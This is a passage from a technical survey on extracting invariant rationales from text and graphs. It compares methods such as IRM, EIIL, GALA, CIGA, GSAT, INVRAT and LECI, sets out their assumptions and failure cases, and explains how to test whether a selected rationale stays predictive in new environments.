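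Even when IRM is solved exactly and identifies all the invariances, it can select a poor one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, each invariant on its own but not in combination. Using the first gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while using the second gives a loss between 0.455 and 0.5, depending on the environment. A loss of 0.5 is no better than ignoring the input. If the training environments all come from the low-loss end of that range, IRM selects the second feature, which can be useless in other environments.

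In December 2026, Lopez-Paz described IRM as doubly underspecified because researchers see only some of the environments and finitely many examples from each. Lopez-Paz also found that there is still no general recipe for choosing environments.

### When the environments are unknown

If the environments aren't recorded, the data form a single pool. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with two-piece graphs adapted from Kamath and colleagues' example. Each graph has an invariant piece that disagrees with the label with probability α and a spurious piece that disagrees with probability β. The two pieces are independent given the label, as in the PIIF case.

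Suppose two environments, (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), are equally large. Pooling them gives (0.2, 0.2). The table compares this account, in which piece 1 is invariant, with one in which the pieces swap roles.

| Pieces that match the label | Piece 1 invariant: environments 1 and 2 | Piece 2 invariant: environments 1 and 2 | Pool, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72%, 56% | 72%, 56% | 64% |
| Only piece 1 | 8%, 24% | 18%, 14% | 16% |
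| Only piece 2 | 18%, 14% | 8%, 24% | 16% |
| Neither | 2%, 6% | 2%, 6% | 4% |

The question is easy to answer with environment labels. In the first account, piece 1 matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while in the second it matches 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Without environment labels, the two accounts give identical data, so no algorithm can succeed on both.

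The problem does not require a tie between the pieces. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, had already given an example where one signal is stronger. In one account of the data, piece 1 is invariant and disagrees with the label 25% of the time, while piece 2 disagrees 20% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. In the other account, piece 2 is invariant and disagrees 15% of the time, while piece 1 disagrees 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other. Pooling the environments gives the same disagreement rates in both accounts, 25% for piece 1 and 15% for piece 2. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that whenever spurious features are present, some other process with different invariant features could have produced the same pooled data.

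### Generating environments

Some methods, including Wu and colleagues' and the later GREA, try to create the missing environments by combining candidate rationales from some graphs with remainders from others. Each new graph keeps the label that came with its rationale. This works if the candidate rationale is right. Starting from a pool of (0.25, 0.15), recombining produces (0.25, 0.5), where the spurious piece no longer predicts the label.

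But the spurious piece is the better predictor in this pool, so a model may well select it first. If it does, the method keeps the spurious piece together with its label and attaches invariant pieces from random graphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues prove that the result is (0.5, 0.15), which means the invariant piece now matches the label only by chance, while the spurious piece is as predictive as before. Training on these graphs will reinforce the model's reliance on the spurious piece.

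The proof assumes that the first guess is completely reversed. A partly correct guess would do less damage, but the procedure has no independent way to detect the error.

### Inferring environments

Other methods try to recover the environments by sorting the examples. Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, starts with an ERM model and looks for the split of the training data that makes the model's relation to the label vary most. It then trains an invariant model on the two groups. If the ERM model relies entirely on colour, the ideal split puts the examples whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour's relation to the label then reverses between the groups, while shape's relation to the label stays the same.

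So EIIL depends on the first model relying on the spurious feature. Lin and colleagues tested this with a second version of the coloured digits in which colour is invariant and shape is spurious. The table gives accuracy in percent after the spurious correlation reverses.

| Method | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

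EIIL slightly outperforms IRM on the standard version without needing environment labels, but it fails on the other version because it again discards colour. It succeeds on the standard version because its assumption happens to suit that benchmark.

Searching for the largest violation of invariance can also make the invariant feature look unstable. Creager and colleagues note that putting all positive examples in one environment and all negative ones in the other achieves the largest violation, but this split makes every feature look unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that letting a method assign each example to an environment freely allows splits of this kind, which can make their own method exclude invariant features.

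In *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduce GIL, which clusters graphs by their estimated remainders and treats each cluster as an environment. They tested it on synthetic graphs made by attaching a motif to a base, like those of Wu and colleagues. With the inferred environments, accuracy was 55.4% when the base was uninformative and 46.0% when it matched the motif 90% of the time. With the true environments, accuracy was 55.4% and 46.2%.

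The inferred environments were therefore as useful as the true ones, but this may be because neither had much effect. Li and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.00001 for this dataset, the smallest they tried. The motif also determined the label completely, so it was the stronger signal by design. Their proof that GIL's target is optimal does not cover the difficult cases either. It assumes that the invariant subgraph is independent of the remainder and that the label is a function of the invariant subgraph plus independent noise, so the remainder has no link to the label.

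### Two assumptions, and whether anyone can check them

Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions as the minimum for finding the invariant subgraph without environment labels. *Variation sufficiency* requires that every spurious piece have a different relation to the label in at least two training environments, while the invariant piece keeps the same one. In symbols, for every spurious piece G_s there are training environments 1 and 2 such that

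$$P_1(Y \mid G_s) \neq P_2(Y \mid G_s), \qquad P_1(Y \mid G_c) = P_2(Y \mid G_c)$$

where G_c is the invariant piece. *Variation consistency* concerns how strongly each piece is tied to the label. With C and S as the hidden quantities behind the two pieces, it requires that in every training environment

$$H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$$

Lower entropy here means a stronger link. In two-piece graphs with disagreement rates below 50%, the condition amounts to α ≠ β. As written, it allows even the tied example, since 0.2 differs from both 0.1 and 0.3. Chen, Bian and colleagues explain that the relationship between the strengths should be consistent, which suggests a stricter requirement that the same signal be stronger in every environment. The tied example fails this requirement because the spurious piece is stronger in one environment and weaker in the other.

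They say that variation consistency also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it does not, even on the stricter reading. In the account where piece 1 is invariant, the spurious piece is stronger in both environments, with disagreement rates of 20% and 10%, against 25% for the invariant piece. In the other account, the invariant piece is stronger in both, with a rate of 15%, against 20% and 30% for the spurious piece. Both accounts satisfy both assumptions and produce identical pooled data. The assumptions may be necessary for a method that covers all two-piece graphs, but they are not enough to identify the invariant piece from pooled data.

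A practitioner with environment labels can check variation sufficiency for a named suspect, such as the scaffold, by comparing how often each scaffold goes with activity in each laboratory. If the relation changes, the scaffold alone is not an invariant rationale. If it doesn't, the scaffold may be invariant or the laboratories may be too alike, and one cannot tell which from the data. No one can list every spurious piece in advance, either. Checking variation consistency requires knowing which pieces are invariant and which are spurious, but the method is supposed to find that out. Chen, Bian and colleagues defend this assumption with domain knowledge, arguing that the way people collect molecules is unlikely to reverse the relative strength of a functional group and a scaffold. That may be a good reason in a particular case, but a chemist has to supply it.

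### How GALA uses a model's mistakes

GALA, the method Chen, Bian and colleagues propose, first trains an assistant model with ERM and separates the training graphs into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. It then trains an extractor to select subgraphs that are similar across graphs with the same label but different assistant predictions, and dissimilar across graphs with different labels but the same assistant prediction. A limit on subgraph size prevents the extractor from selecting the whole graph.

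In the pool where piece 1 disagrees with the label in 25% of graphs and piece 2 in 15%, an ideal ERM model follows piece 2 whenever the pieces conflict. Piece 2 therefore matches the label in every graph the model classifies correctly and in none that it misclassifies. If two graphs have the same label but the model classifies only one correctly, they always differ in piece 2 and share piece 1 62.5% of the time, so the extractor should learn to select piece 1. This is correct if piece 2 is spurious. In Lin and colleagues' other account, piece 1 is spurious, and the same calculation leads GALA to select it.

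The theorem behind GALA also requires that, once the label is known, the spurious pieces in the two groups carry no information about each other. Since the two main assumptions don't distinguish between the accounts, this requirement must, but checking it also requires knowing which piece is spurious.

Chen, Bian and colleagues argue that GALA also works when the invariant signal is stronger, because the assistant then learns both signals. In the binary example, however, the ideal classifier's decisions follow only the stronger signal. Real networks may behave differently, so the experiments are important for judging the claim.

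These used graphs with three classes and varied the strength of each signal. The table gives accuracy in percent on test graphs where the spurious piece is no longer biased towards the label. CIGA, a 2022 method by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, selects what graphs with the same label have in common. DisC tries to learn the spurious subgraph first and then use the rest of the graph. The oracle is a reference for the attainable accuracy. This accuracy can exceed the invariant strength because the generator replaces the remaining pieces at random, and some still match.

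| Method | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Invariant 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Invariant 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| GREA (generates environments) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 50.3 | 39.0 |
| MoleOOD (infers environments) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL (infers environments) | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| DisC | 60.5 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
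| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

When the invariant signal is stronger, GREA, GIL, CIGA and GALA all come within three points of the oracle. Much of their advantage over ERM may come from having an extractor, since a network with an extractor reached 83.8% and 83.1% with ordinary training. When the spurious signal is stronger, only GALA stays reasonably close to the oracle, and in the last column it beats CIGA by 29 points.

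Signal strength does not explain all the results in the table. MoleOOD does worse than ERM in all four columns, and so does DisC, even though DisC is meant for data with a stronger spurious signal. Chen, Bian and colleagues also tested IRM, which did about as well as ERM, but they used two random halves of the training data as its environments. The halves differ only by sampling error, so variation sufficiency fails and we can learn little about IRM from the result.

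GALA's success does not contradict the impossibility result, because the researchers had more than a single pool of data. They chose training settings, including GALA's penalty weight, using validation graphs in which the spurious signal was weaker than in the training graphs. The validation graphs are in effect a second environment that contains evidence about which signal is unstable. All the methods had access to them, so GALA's lead is still informative, but the experiment does not show that GALA could find the invariant piece without such evidence.

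### Which signal is stronger

Before choosing a method for pooled data, a practitioner should ask whether the invariant or the spurious signal is stronger. Lin and colleagues' simulations with EIIL illustrate how much this matters. The invariant feature predicted the label with fixed reliability, while the spurious feature was more reliable in the first half of the time period than in the second. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, across four test environments.

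| Invariant reliability | Average spurious reliability | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 0.85 | 57.3 | 16.8 |
| 0.9 | about 0.90 | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 0.9 | about 0.95 | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 0.8 | about 0.85 | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 0.8 | about 0.90 | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| 0.8 | about 0.95 | 7.6 | 59.4 |

EIIL makes results much worse in the one case where the invariant feature is clearly stronger than the spurious one, and helps most where the spurious feature is much stronger. CIGA is instead weak when the spurious feature is stronger.

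It is usually unknown whether a spurious feature predicts the label better than the invariant one, and accuracy on the pooled data does not reveal this. Knowing how the labels were produced sometimes helps. If the rationale determines the label almost completely, as in the synthetic motif graphs, a spurious feature can hardly predict it better. If the labels are noisy, as in the coloured digits, a spurious feature can easily be more predictive than the invariant one.

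Otherwise, the researcher needs information from outside the pool. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, infers environments from a recorded variable such as time or location. Once the invariant features are known, the variable must add nothing about the label, however one divides its values. Some division must also expose each spurious feature. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient and necessary for their method. In the simulation in the table's first row, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4%, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%).

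ZIN's accuracy depends on which variables it is given. Lin and colleagues tested it on predicting whether people in photographs were smiling, in data where smiling correlated with gender. They gave it annotations other than gender, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. In a test on satellite data, ZIN identified land cover in Africa more accurately with location than with climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute this to climate containing information about land cover, which violates the first of their conditions.

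That condition is an invariance claim, so nobody can test it without already knowing the invariant features. A practitioner can argue for it from how the data arose, or collect a small labelled sample where the suspected spurious link is weak or reversed. In the scaffold example, this could mean testing molecules with the functional group on unusual scaffolds, and molecules with the usual scaffolds but without the group.

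## Extracting a candidate rationale

A rationale extractor returns some part of every input, whether or not an invariant part exists, so its output is only a candidate to be tested. Most extraction methods also rely on an assumption about the rest of the input. If a method assumes that the rest adds no information about the label, the candidate it finds is not evidence for that assumption.

Below, Z is the part an extractor selects and R is everything it leaves out. C and S are still the true rationale and the true remainder.

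### The most predictive part

Most extractors for text, including Lei and colleagues', follow the maximum mutual information criterion (MMI). They select the part of the input that reveals the most about the label:

$$\max_Z \; I(Y; Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual implementation. The extractor gives each word a probability and uses it to sample whether to keep the word. The extractor and predictor are trained together to minimise the predictor's cross-entropy. The lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach is H(Y | Z), so minimising it maximises the mutual information between the label Y and the selected words Z.

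Without further limits, the whole text would always be a solution. Chang and colleagues describe two ways to limit the selection. One adds a penalty for selecting more or less than a target share of the words and another for each switch between selected and unselected words. This allows several separate passages, but their method has three weights to tune. The other scores every position and selects a single block of fixed length, so it can't cover a rationale that the reviewer splits between two distant sentences.

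MMI cannot distinguish a cause from an equally predictive correlate, because I(Y; Z) depends only on how strongly Y and Z are associated. In the first environment of the binary beer example, all three passages are equally predictive, so MMI's choice of a single passage is arbitrary. If the verdict matched the score 95% of the time, MMI would select it no matter how many reviews were available.

### A predictor that sees the environment

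Chang and colleagues designed their method, INVRAT, to break such ties using environment labels. It has an extractor and two predictors. Both predictors see the selected words, but only one also sees which environment the review comes from. Training alternates between them: the predictors learn to predict the label from the current selection, and then the extractor changes the selection to reduce

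$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

Here L_i is the loss of the predictor that does not see the environment, L_e is the loss of the predictor that does, and λ sets the weight on the gap between them. The function h increases with the gap; it can be the gap itself, or the gap with negative values set to zero. The extractor is therefore trained to select words that predict the label well and for which knowing the environment does not improve the prediction.

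If both predictors are flexible enough and fully trained, L_i equals H(Y | Z) and L_e equals H(Y | Z, E). Their difference is I(Y; E | Z), which is zero exactly when Y is independent of E given Z, so a zero gap means that the selection is invariant. The argument doesn't involve the remainder R, so INVRAT assumes nothing about it. The argument does depend on good training, because if the predictor that receives the environment has not yet learned to use it, the gap appears to be zero for any selection.

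The gap can be very small even for a part that is not invariant. Suppose the two environments in the beer example contribute equally many reviews. For the verdict, L_i is 0.46733 bits and L_e is 0.46565, a gap of 0.00168. For the smell sentence, both are 0.46900. The verdict has the lower ordinary loss, so if h is the gap itself, INVRAT selects the smell sentence only when λ is about 1 or more. In a sample of about 860 reviews, chance alone would on average produce a gap that large on the training data for a perfectly invariant part. Brands that differ more would be easier to work with, so it helps to choose environments that differ strongly.

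### Limits on information and size

Extractors for graphs usually score edges. A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and a further step turns the lists for an edge's two nodes into a score. The extractor then keeps some of the edges, but keeping a fixed number works badly for molecules. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) point out in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* that the groups that make a molecule poorly soluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms, and that several relevant groups can be scattered across one molecule.

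Their method, GSAT, limits information instead of size. It gives each edge a probability p and keeps the edge with that probability in each round of training. The loss combines the prediction error with a weighted penalty for each edge:

$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{r} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

The default value of r is 0.7. An edge that appears 70% of the time has no penalty, one that always appears has a penalty of 0.515 bits, and one that never appears has a penalty of 1.737 bits. The probabilities of edges that don't help prediction therefore move towards 0.7. An edge's probability gets close to 1 only if including it every time reduces the prediction error enough to outweigh the penalty. These high-probability edges are the candidate rationale. During training, the predictor still receives most of the other edges, with some dropped at random.

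Miao and colleagues present a theorem that the underlying objective, I(Y; Z) − β I(Z; G), where G is the whole graph, selects the true rationale for any β from 0 to 1. They assume that Y = f(C) + ε, where f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of the graph. Invertibility means that each class has only one possible rationale. Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that this assumption does not hold in general. For example, it fails when two different functional groups can each make a molecule active.

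The theorem also fails when the labels are noisy, because its proof assumes that the rationale can be recovered exactly from the label. Suppose a binary rationale matches a balanced label 90% of the time. Selecting it provides 0.531 bits about the label and one bit about the graph, so the objective is 0.531 − β. Selecting nothing gives zero, which is better when β is above 0.531. The guarantee therefore covers only labels that the rationale determines exactly, so that the rest of the graph adds no information about them. With noisy labels, a spurious piece that matches the label 95% of the time scores 0.714 − β, which is higher than the rationale's score for every β, because the limit on information is the same for causes and correlates.

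Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, return to a size limit but make it generous. They argue that when some spurious edges are strongly tied to the label, methods that search for the invariant edges often give low scores to part of the rationale. Most spurious edges are only weakly tied to the label and are easier to recognise. Their method, PrunE, therefore tries to remove uninformative edges. It adds two terms to ordinary training:

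- a penalty when the share of edges kept departs from a budget, usually 50%, 75% or 85%
- a small penalty that pushes the lowest-scoring edges towards a probability near zero.

Removing useful edges would raise the prediction loss, so the edge budget should remove the others instead. On motif graphs, Yao and colleagues took each method's top-ranked edges, 1.5 times as many as the motif contains. PrunE's selection included more of the motif than those of GSAT, CIGA and one other method.

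The PrunE paper also acknowledges that a few spurious edges with strong links to the label can remain, which is hard to reconcile with its theorem that the trained selector keeps only the invariant subgraph. The budget makes this harder still, because keeping half of a 30-edge graph that contains a six-edge motif means keeping at least nine edges from outside the motif. PrunE's objective doesn't refer to environments, so it is closer to MMI with a large edge budget than to a search for invariance. It suits someone who would rather keep some of the remainder than lose part of the rationale. This is a drawback for testing whether the remainder is informative, because the most informative spurious edges are the most likely to be selected.

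### Learning from what is left over

The methods so far evaluate a candidate by what it contains. Others also use the rest of the input, but they differ in the properties they require it to have.

DIR, the graph method of Wu and colleagues, combines each candidate with remainders from other graphs. The extractor keeps a fixed share of the edges with the highest scores and stores the rest of each graph in a memory bank. One classifier predicts the label from the candidate, and another from a remainder drawn from the bank. DIR multiplies the first prediction by a factor between 0 and 1 that it computes from the second, and measures the loss of the result. After repeating this with many remainders s, it minimises

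$$\mathrm{mean}_s(\text{loss}_s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{variance}_s(\text{loss}_s)$$

If the candidate is the true rationale, swapping the remainder should not change the label, so a predictor that relies on the rationale should do equally well with every remainder. The multiplication also changes how much each example affects training. Suppose trees usually accompany houses. A house paired with a tree then has a smaller loss than a house paired with a wheel, because the tree already predicts the right class, so the model learns less from it. For new graphs, DIR uses only the prediction from the candidate.

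DIR assumes that, in every distribution, the remainder adds nothing about the label once the rationale is known. If that is false, the guarantee is weaker, and a selection can satisfy the assumption only by including every part of the remainder that adds information. For a beer review, this would mean selecting the verdict along with the smell sentence.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best predictor based on the true rationale satisfies their principle, provided that the rest of the input does not cause the rationale. Their argument for the converse is weaker because it assumes that only one suitable rationale exists and compares two predictors that both receive it. This shows that the predictor is unique, but not that the extractor will find the rationale. Chen, Bian and colleagues showed that if the extractor starts with a spurious part of the input that is more predictive than the rationale,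 recombination reinforces the mistake.

Keeping a fixed share of the edges is another problem. Wu and colleagues kept 25% in the motif graphs but 80% in a set of molecules, which is too much to isolate a functional group well. They also describe a case in which no selection of edges would work. Each graph contains several houses, the label is the type of motif, and the spurious signal is whether the houses form a line or a ring. Cutting the ring to remove the signal can also remove part of the rationale.

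Liu and colleagues propose judging a candidate rationale Z in text by how much the prediction changes when Z is removed, leaving the remainder R. Their criterion, maximising the remaining discrepancy (MRD), measures this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y | X) and P(Y | R), where X is the full text and Y is the label. The average divergence is I(Y; Z | R), the information about the label lost by removing Z. If the rest of the text adds nothing about the label once the true rationale is known, removing a spurious passage or meaningless words leaves the prediction unchanged, and only removing part of the rationale changes it.

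Under Liu and colleagues' assumption, the rationale is at least as predictive as any spurious passage, so MMI's best solution would already be correct. The argument for MRD is that it makes that solution easier to reach in training. Under MMI, an extractor that starts on meaningless words can improve by moving to either a spurious passage or the rationale, and it may get stuck on the spurious passage. A penalty on spurious passages is hard to set. If it is too small, the extractor may still select them, and if it is too large, it hides the difference between the rationale and noise.

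In the beer example, the assumption holds for the palate sentence, which depends only on the other two passages, but not for the verdict. Removing the palate sentence loses no information about the label, so MRD correctly treats it as noise. Removing either the smell sentence or the verdict loses 0.13 bits, so MRD still scores them equally. Repetition causes a different problem. If a reviewer praises the smell in two equivalent sentences, removing either one loses no information, so MRD doesn't favor selecting either unless the length limit allows both.

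The chain rule gives I(Y; X) = I(Y; R) + I(Y; Z | R), where Z is the selected part of the input and R is the remainder. I(Y; X) does not depend on the selection, so maximising I(Y; Z | R), the label information lost when Z is removed, is the same as minimising I(Y; R), the label information in the remainder. CIGA, the method of Chen and colleagues, instead maximises I(Y; R).

CIGA assumes that graphs with the same label have similar rationales across environments, while the rest of each graph varies. Its first version selects subgraphs that predict the label and share as much information as possible with the subgraphs selected from other graphs with that label. In practice, it turns each selected subgraph into a list of numbers and trains these lists to be similar for graphs with the same label and different for graphs with different labels. This version requires the size of the rationale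 to be known, because otherwise the whole graph would also be a solution.

The second version replaces the known size with a condition on the remainder:

$$\max \; I(Z; Y) + I(R; Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(R; Y) \le I(Z; Y)$$

The selected subgraphs must still agree within each label. If Z contains a spurious piece that the rationale makes redundant, moving it to R leaves I(Z; Y) unchanged and can increase I(R; Y), so the objective favours this. The condition stops the rationale itself from ending up in R. CIGA allows and even rewards a remainder that predicts the label, so finding label information in the remainder of a trained CIGA model would not contradict its assumptions.

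CIGA assumes that the rationale C is at least as tightly tied to the label as the remainder S is, or H(C | Y) ≤ H(S | Y). Chen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the labelling process uses only C. Noisy labels can undermine the argument. In the earlier pool, where the invariant piece disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the spurious piece 15%, the invariant piece carries 0.189 bits about the label and the spurious piece 0.390. The condition therefore fails if the invariant piece is selected as the rationale and holds if the spurious piece is. GALA tries to handle this case by using an assistant model's mistakes. Gui and colleagues find that CIGA's proof also assumes that any spurious pieces in the selection are independent of those left out. A shared environment can easily make them dependent.

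### Parts whose own distribution stays put

Gui and colleagues use environment labels in their method, LECI. Like INVRAT it has extra modules that compete with the extractor, but they answer different questions. One tries to identify the environment from the selected subgraph, and the other tries to predict the label from the remainder. The extractor learns to make both fail while an ordinary predictor learns the label from the selection. LECI thereby aims at two conditions:

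$$Z \perp E \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \perp Y$$

The environment condition should keep spurious pieces out of the selection, and the label condition should keep parts of the rationale out of the remainder. Neither condition is enough alone, and in one of Gui and colleagues' experiments, using just one gave worse results than using neither. They suggest that the label module is necessary because the extractor either keeps or drops each edge, so the ordinary predictor gets only a weak signal about useful edges it dropped.

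The label condition is appropriate when the environment alone produces the remainder. But in the FIIF and PIIF processes, even the true remainder predicts the label. Gui and colleagues therefore relax the condition for these cases. Among the selections that satisfy the environment condition, LECI should choose the one whose remainder has the least information about the label. This works because adding pieces of the rationale to the true remainder cannot reduce its information about the label.

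The environment condition is stronger than invariance, which requires only that P(Y | C) stay the same, because LECI also requires the rationale to be equally common in every environment. A laboratory that tests more molecules with a certain functional group violates this even if the group has the same effect there. The beer example violates it too, because positive smell sentences rise from 50% to 60% between the environments, while positive verdicts rise only from 50% to 56.4%. With equally many reviews from each environment, the smell sentence carries 0.007 bits about the environment and the verdict 0.003, so the environment condition favours the verdict. A spurious piece can also pass the environment condition if it is equally common in all environments, and if it predicts the label, the label condition favours selecting it. Gui and colleagues list environment labels as the only extra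 information LECI needs, but the labels help only if every spurious piece varies with the environment and the rationale does not.

Qiu and colleagues' method, IDG, uses a related idea that does not require environment labels. They assume that environments change the remainder more than the rationale, so they look for the subgraph whose distribution shifts least. Since this shift is hard to measure directly, they use the norm (length) of the vector that the predictor computes for the selected subgraph as a proxy. They found that norms were smaller on test graphs from new environments than on training graphs, and fell further as they randomly replaced more edges. They attribute this to a trained network responding mainly to a few directions in its inputs, with which unfamiliar inputs align poorly. IDG's extractor therefore minimises the prediction loss while favouring subgraphs with large norms.

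According to the theorem behind IDG, the causal subgraph shifts less than any other subgraph. This cannot be true in general. A ring that appears in every molecule does not shift, and under the usual measures of distance, a part of the causal subgraph cannot shift more than the whole. The requirement to predict the label has to exclude such cases, so the criterion doesn't identify the rationale on its own. The evidence for using the norm as a proxy for shift is that it fell when the trained network was given unfamiliar graphs. But the extractor maximises the norm on training graphs, where a spurious piece is as familiar as the rationale and can produce an equally strong response. In the beer example, the smell sentence again shifts more than the verdict, so even a perfect measure of shift would favour the wrong passage.

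The table compares the methods by what they need and where they fail. CIGA stands for its second version.

| Method | Data | Environment labels | Assumption about the remainder | Selects the wrong part when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMI | Text | No | It predicts the label less well than the rationale | A correlate is equally or more predictive |
| INVRAT | Text | Yes | None | The environments don't expose the correlate, or the gap is too small to detect |
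| GSAT | Graphs | No | It adds nothing, because the rationale fixes the label | Labels are noisy and a correlate is more predictive |
| PrunE | Graphs | No | It adds nothing once the rationale is known | Spurious edges are strongly tied to the label |
| DIR | Graphs | No | It adds nothing once the rationale is known | The extractor starts from a more predictive spurious piece |
| MRD | Text | No | It adds nothing once the rationale is known | The remainder does add something, or the text repeats the rationale |
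| CIGA | Graphs | No | It may predict the label, but its tie to the label is no tighter than the rationale's | A spurious piece is more tightly tied to the label |
| LECI | Graphs | Yes | Every piece of it varies with the environment | The rationale is more common in some environments, or a spurious piece is equally common in all |
| IDG | Graphs | No | Its distribution shifts more than the rationale's | The rationale shifts more, or a spurious piece produces a larger norm |

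## Testing whether the rationale predicts equally well in new environments

An extractor learns to select parts of the input that look predictive in the training environments, and some methods also train it to select parts that look stable across them. Data from those environments therefore can't provide independent evidence that the selected part is stable. Testing stability requires labelled examples from environments that weren't used to train the extractor or choose its settings.

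### The procedure

As before, Z is the part the extractor selects, Y is the label and E is the environment.

1. Set aside whole environments, such as every review of certain brands or every molecule from certain assays. A random tenth of each brand's reviews won't do, because a signal that works only within those brands will also work on that tenth. Tuning needs its own held-out environments, separate from those for the final test.
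2. Train the extractor on the remaining environments, freeze it and apply it everywhere, so that Z comes from the same rule in every environment.
3. Compare the labels of inputs with the same rationale, one environment at a time. If Z is the presence of a functional group, this means comparing the share of active molecules among those that contain it. Two texts rarely have the same selected words, so for text one can group inputs by the probability the predictor gives them. This is exact only if that probability equals P(Y | Z). With a poorer predictor, a group can contain different mixtures of rationales in two environments, and its label proportions can differ even though P(Y | Z) does not.
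4. Train two new predictors on the frozen selections from all environments, including the held-out ones, and tell only one of them the environment. Then compare their losses on examples that neither has seen. The difference estimates I(Y; E | Z). INVRAT makes the same comparison during training, but there the extractor is trying to close the gap.

A selection that reveals the environment passes the last step automatically. If the extractor keeps the brand name along with the palate sentence, a predictor can learn a separate relation for each brand, so the environment label adds no information. One should therefore also train a model to identify the environment from Z. If that model nearly always succeeds, few rationales occur in more than one environment, so there is little to compare.

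Balancing the labels can reverse the test's result. Suppose a researcher draws equal numbers of positive and negative reviews from the second environment of the binary beer example, where 58% of reviews are positive. The score then matches a positive smell sentence 86.7% of the time and a negative one 92.6% of the time, while it matches either verdict 90% of the time. The smell sentence now looks unstable and the verdict stable, because selecting on the label changes P(Y | Z) but not P(Z | Y). Chang and colleagues balanced the labels in both of their beer training environments. The test should use the original label proportions, or weights that restore them.

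### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy can fall while P(Y | Z) stays fixed. Suppose that clear sentences about smell match the score 95% of the time and vague ones 60% of the time. If 80% of the sentences are clear in the training brands but only 30% in a new brand, accuracy falls from 88% to 70.5%. It falls because the new brand has more vague sentences, even though each kind of sentence predicts the score as well as before.

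The verdict in the binary beer example shows the reverse. Positive verdicts are more reliable in the second environment and negative ones are less reliable, but the two changes cancel out, so accuracy is 90% in both environments. The same happens with the palate sentence, so accuracy doesn't distinguish between the three passages.

Studies of molecules usually report the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random active molecule above a random inactive one. Random guessing gives 50%. If a new laboratory tests a larger share of active molecules, but the active and inactive molecules each have the same distribution as before, the ROC-AUC stays the same even though P(Y | Z) changes.

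### How many examples the test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether the verdict is stable by comparing positive verdicts in the two environments. The score matches 90% of them in the first and 92.6% in the second. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and wants an 80% chance (the power of the test) of detecting this one. The usual approximation for the number of examples needed from each environment is

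$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.9255 (the unrounded second figure), n is roughly 1,900. Only about half of the reviews have a positive verdict, so the researcher needs about 3,800 reviews from the first environment and 3,400 from the second. A joint test that also uses the negative verdicts needs about 2,100 from each. Detecting a larger difference, such as 0.9 versus 0.8, takes only about 200 examples per environment.

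Many benchmarks are too small to detect modest instability. One dataset that Yao and colleagues use, on whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, has 204 test molecules. Even if all of them had the same rationale and the comparison sample were equally large, the test would reliably detect only a fall from 90% to about 80%. In a drug-binding dataset with 2,725 test molecules, a functional group that occurs in a tenth of them appears in about 270, enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 82%.

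A null result on data like these is weak evidence of stability, so it is better to report a confidence interval for the difference and compare it with a tolerance chosen in advance. An interval from −1 to 3 percentage points supports stability to within 3 points, while one from −9 to 11 is compatible with both stability and a serious failure.

### Film reviews, beer reviews and tweets

Chang and colleagues first tested INVRAT on film reviews with a planted cue. They split 25,000 reviews at random into two training environments and put a comma or a full stop in front of every sentence. The mark agreed with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. It was uninformative in the validation reviews and agreed with the label only 10% or 30% of the time in the test reviews.

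Their version of Lei and colleagues' extractor selected the planted marks in 78.2% of the test reviews, and its accuracy fell from 78.9% on the validation reviews to 72.3% on the test reviews. INVRAT never selected the marks, and its accuracy was 86.7% on the validation reviews and 87.1% on the test reviews. INVRAT clearly succeeded at rejecting an unstable signal, though the researchers chose the settings for both methods on reviews where that signal was useless. The environments were random halves of one dataset, so every selection without the marks was invariant by design. The result therefore doesn't show that the words of film reviews predict ratings equally well elsewhere.

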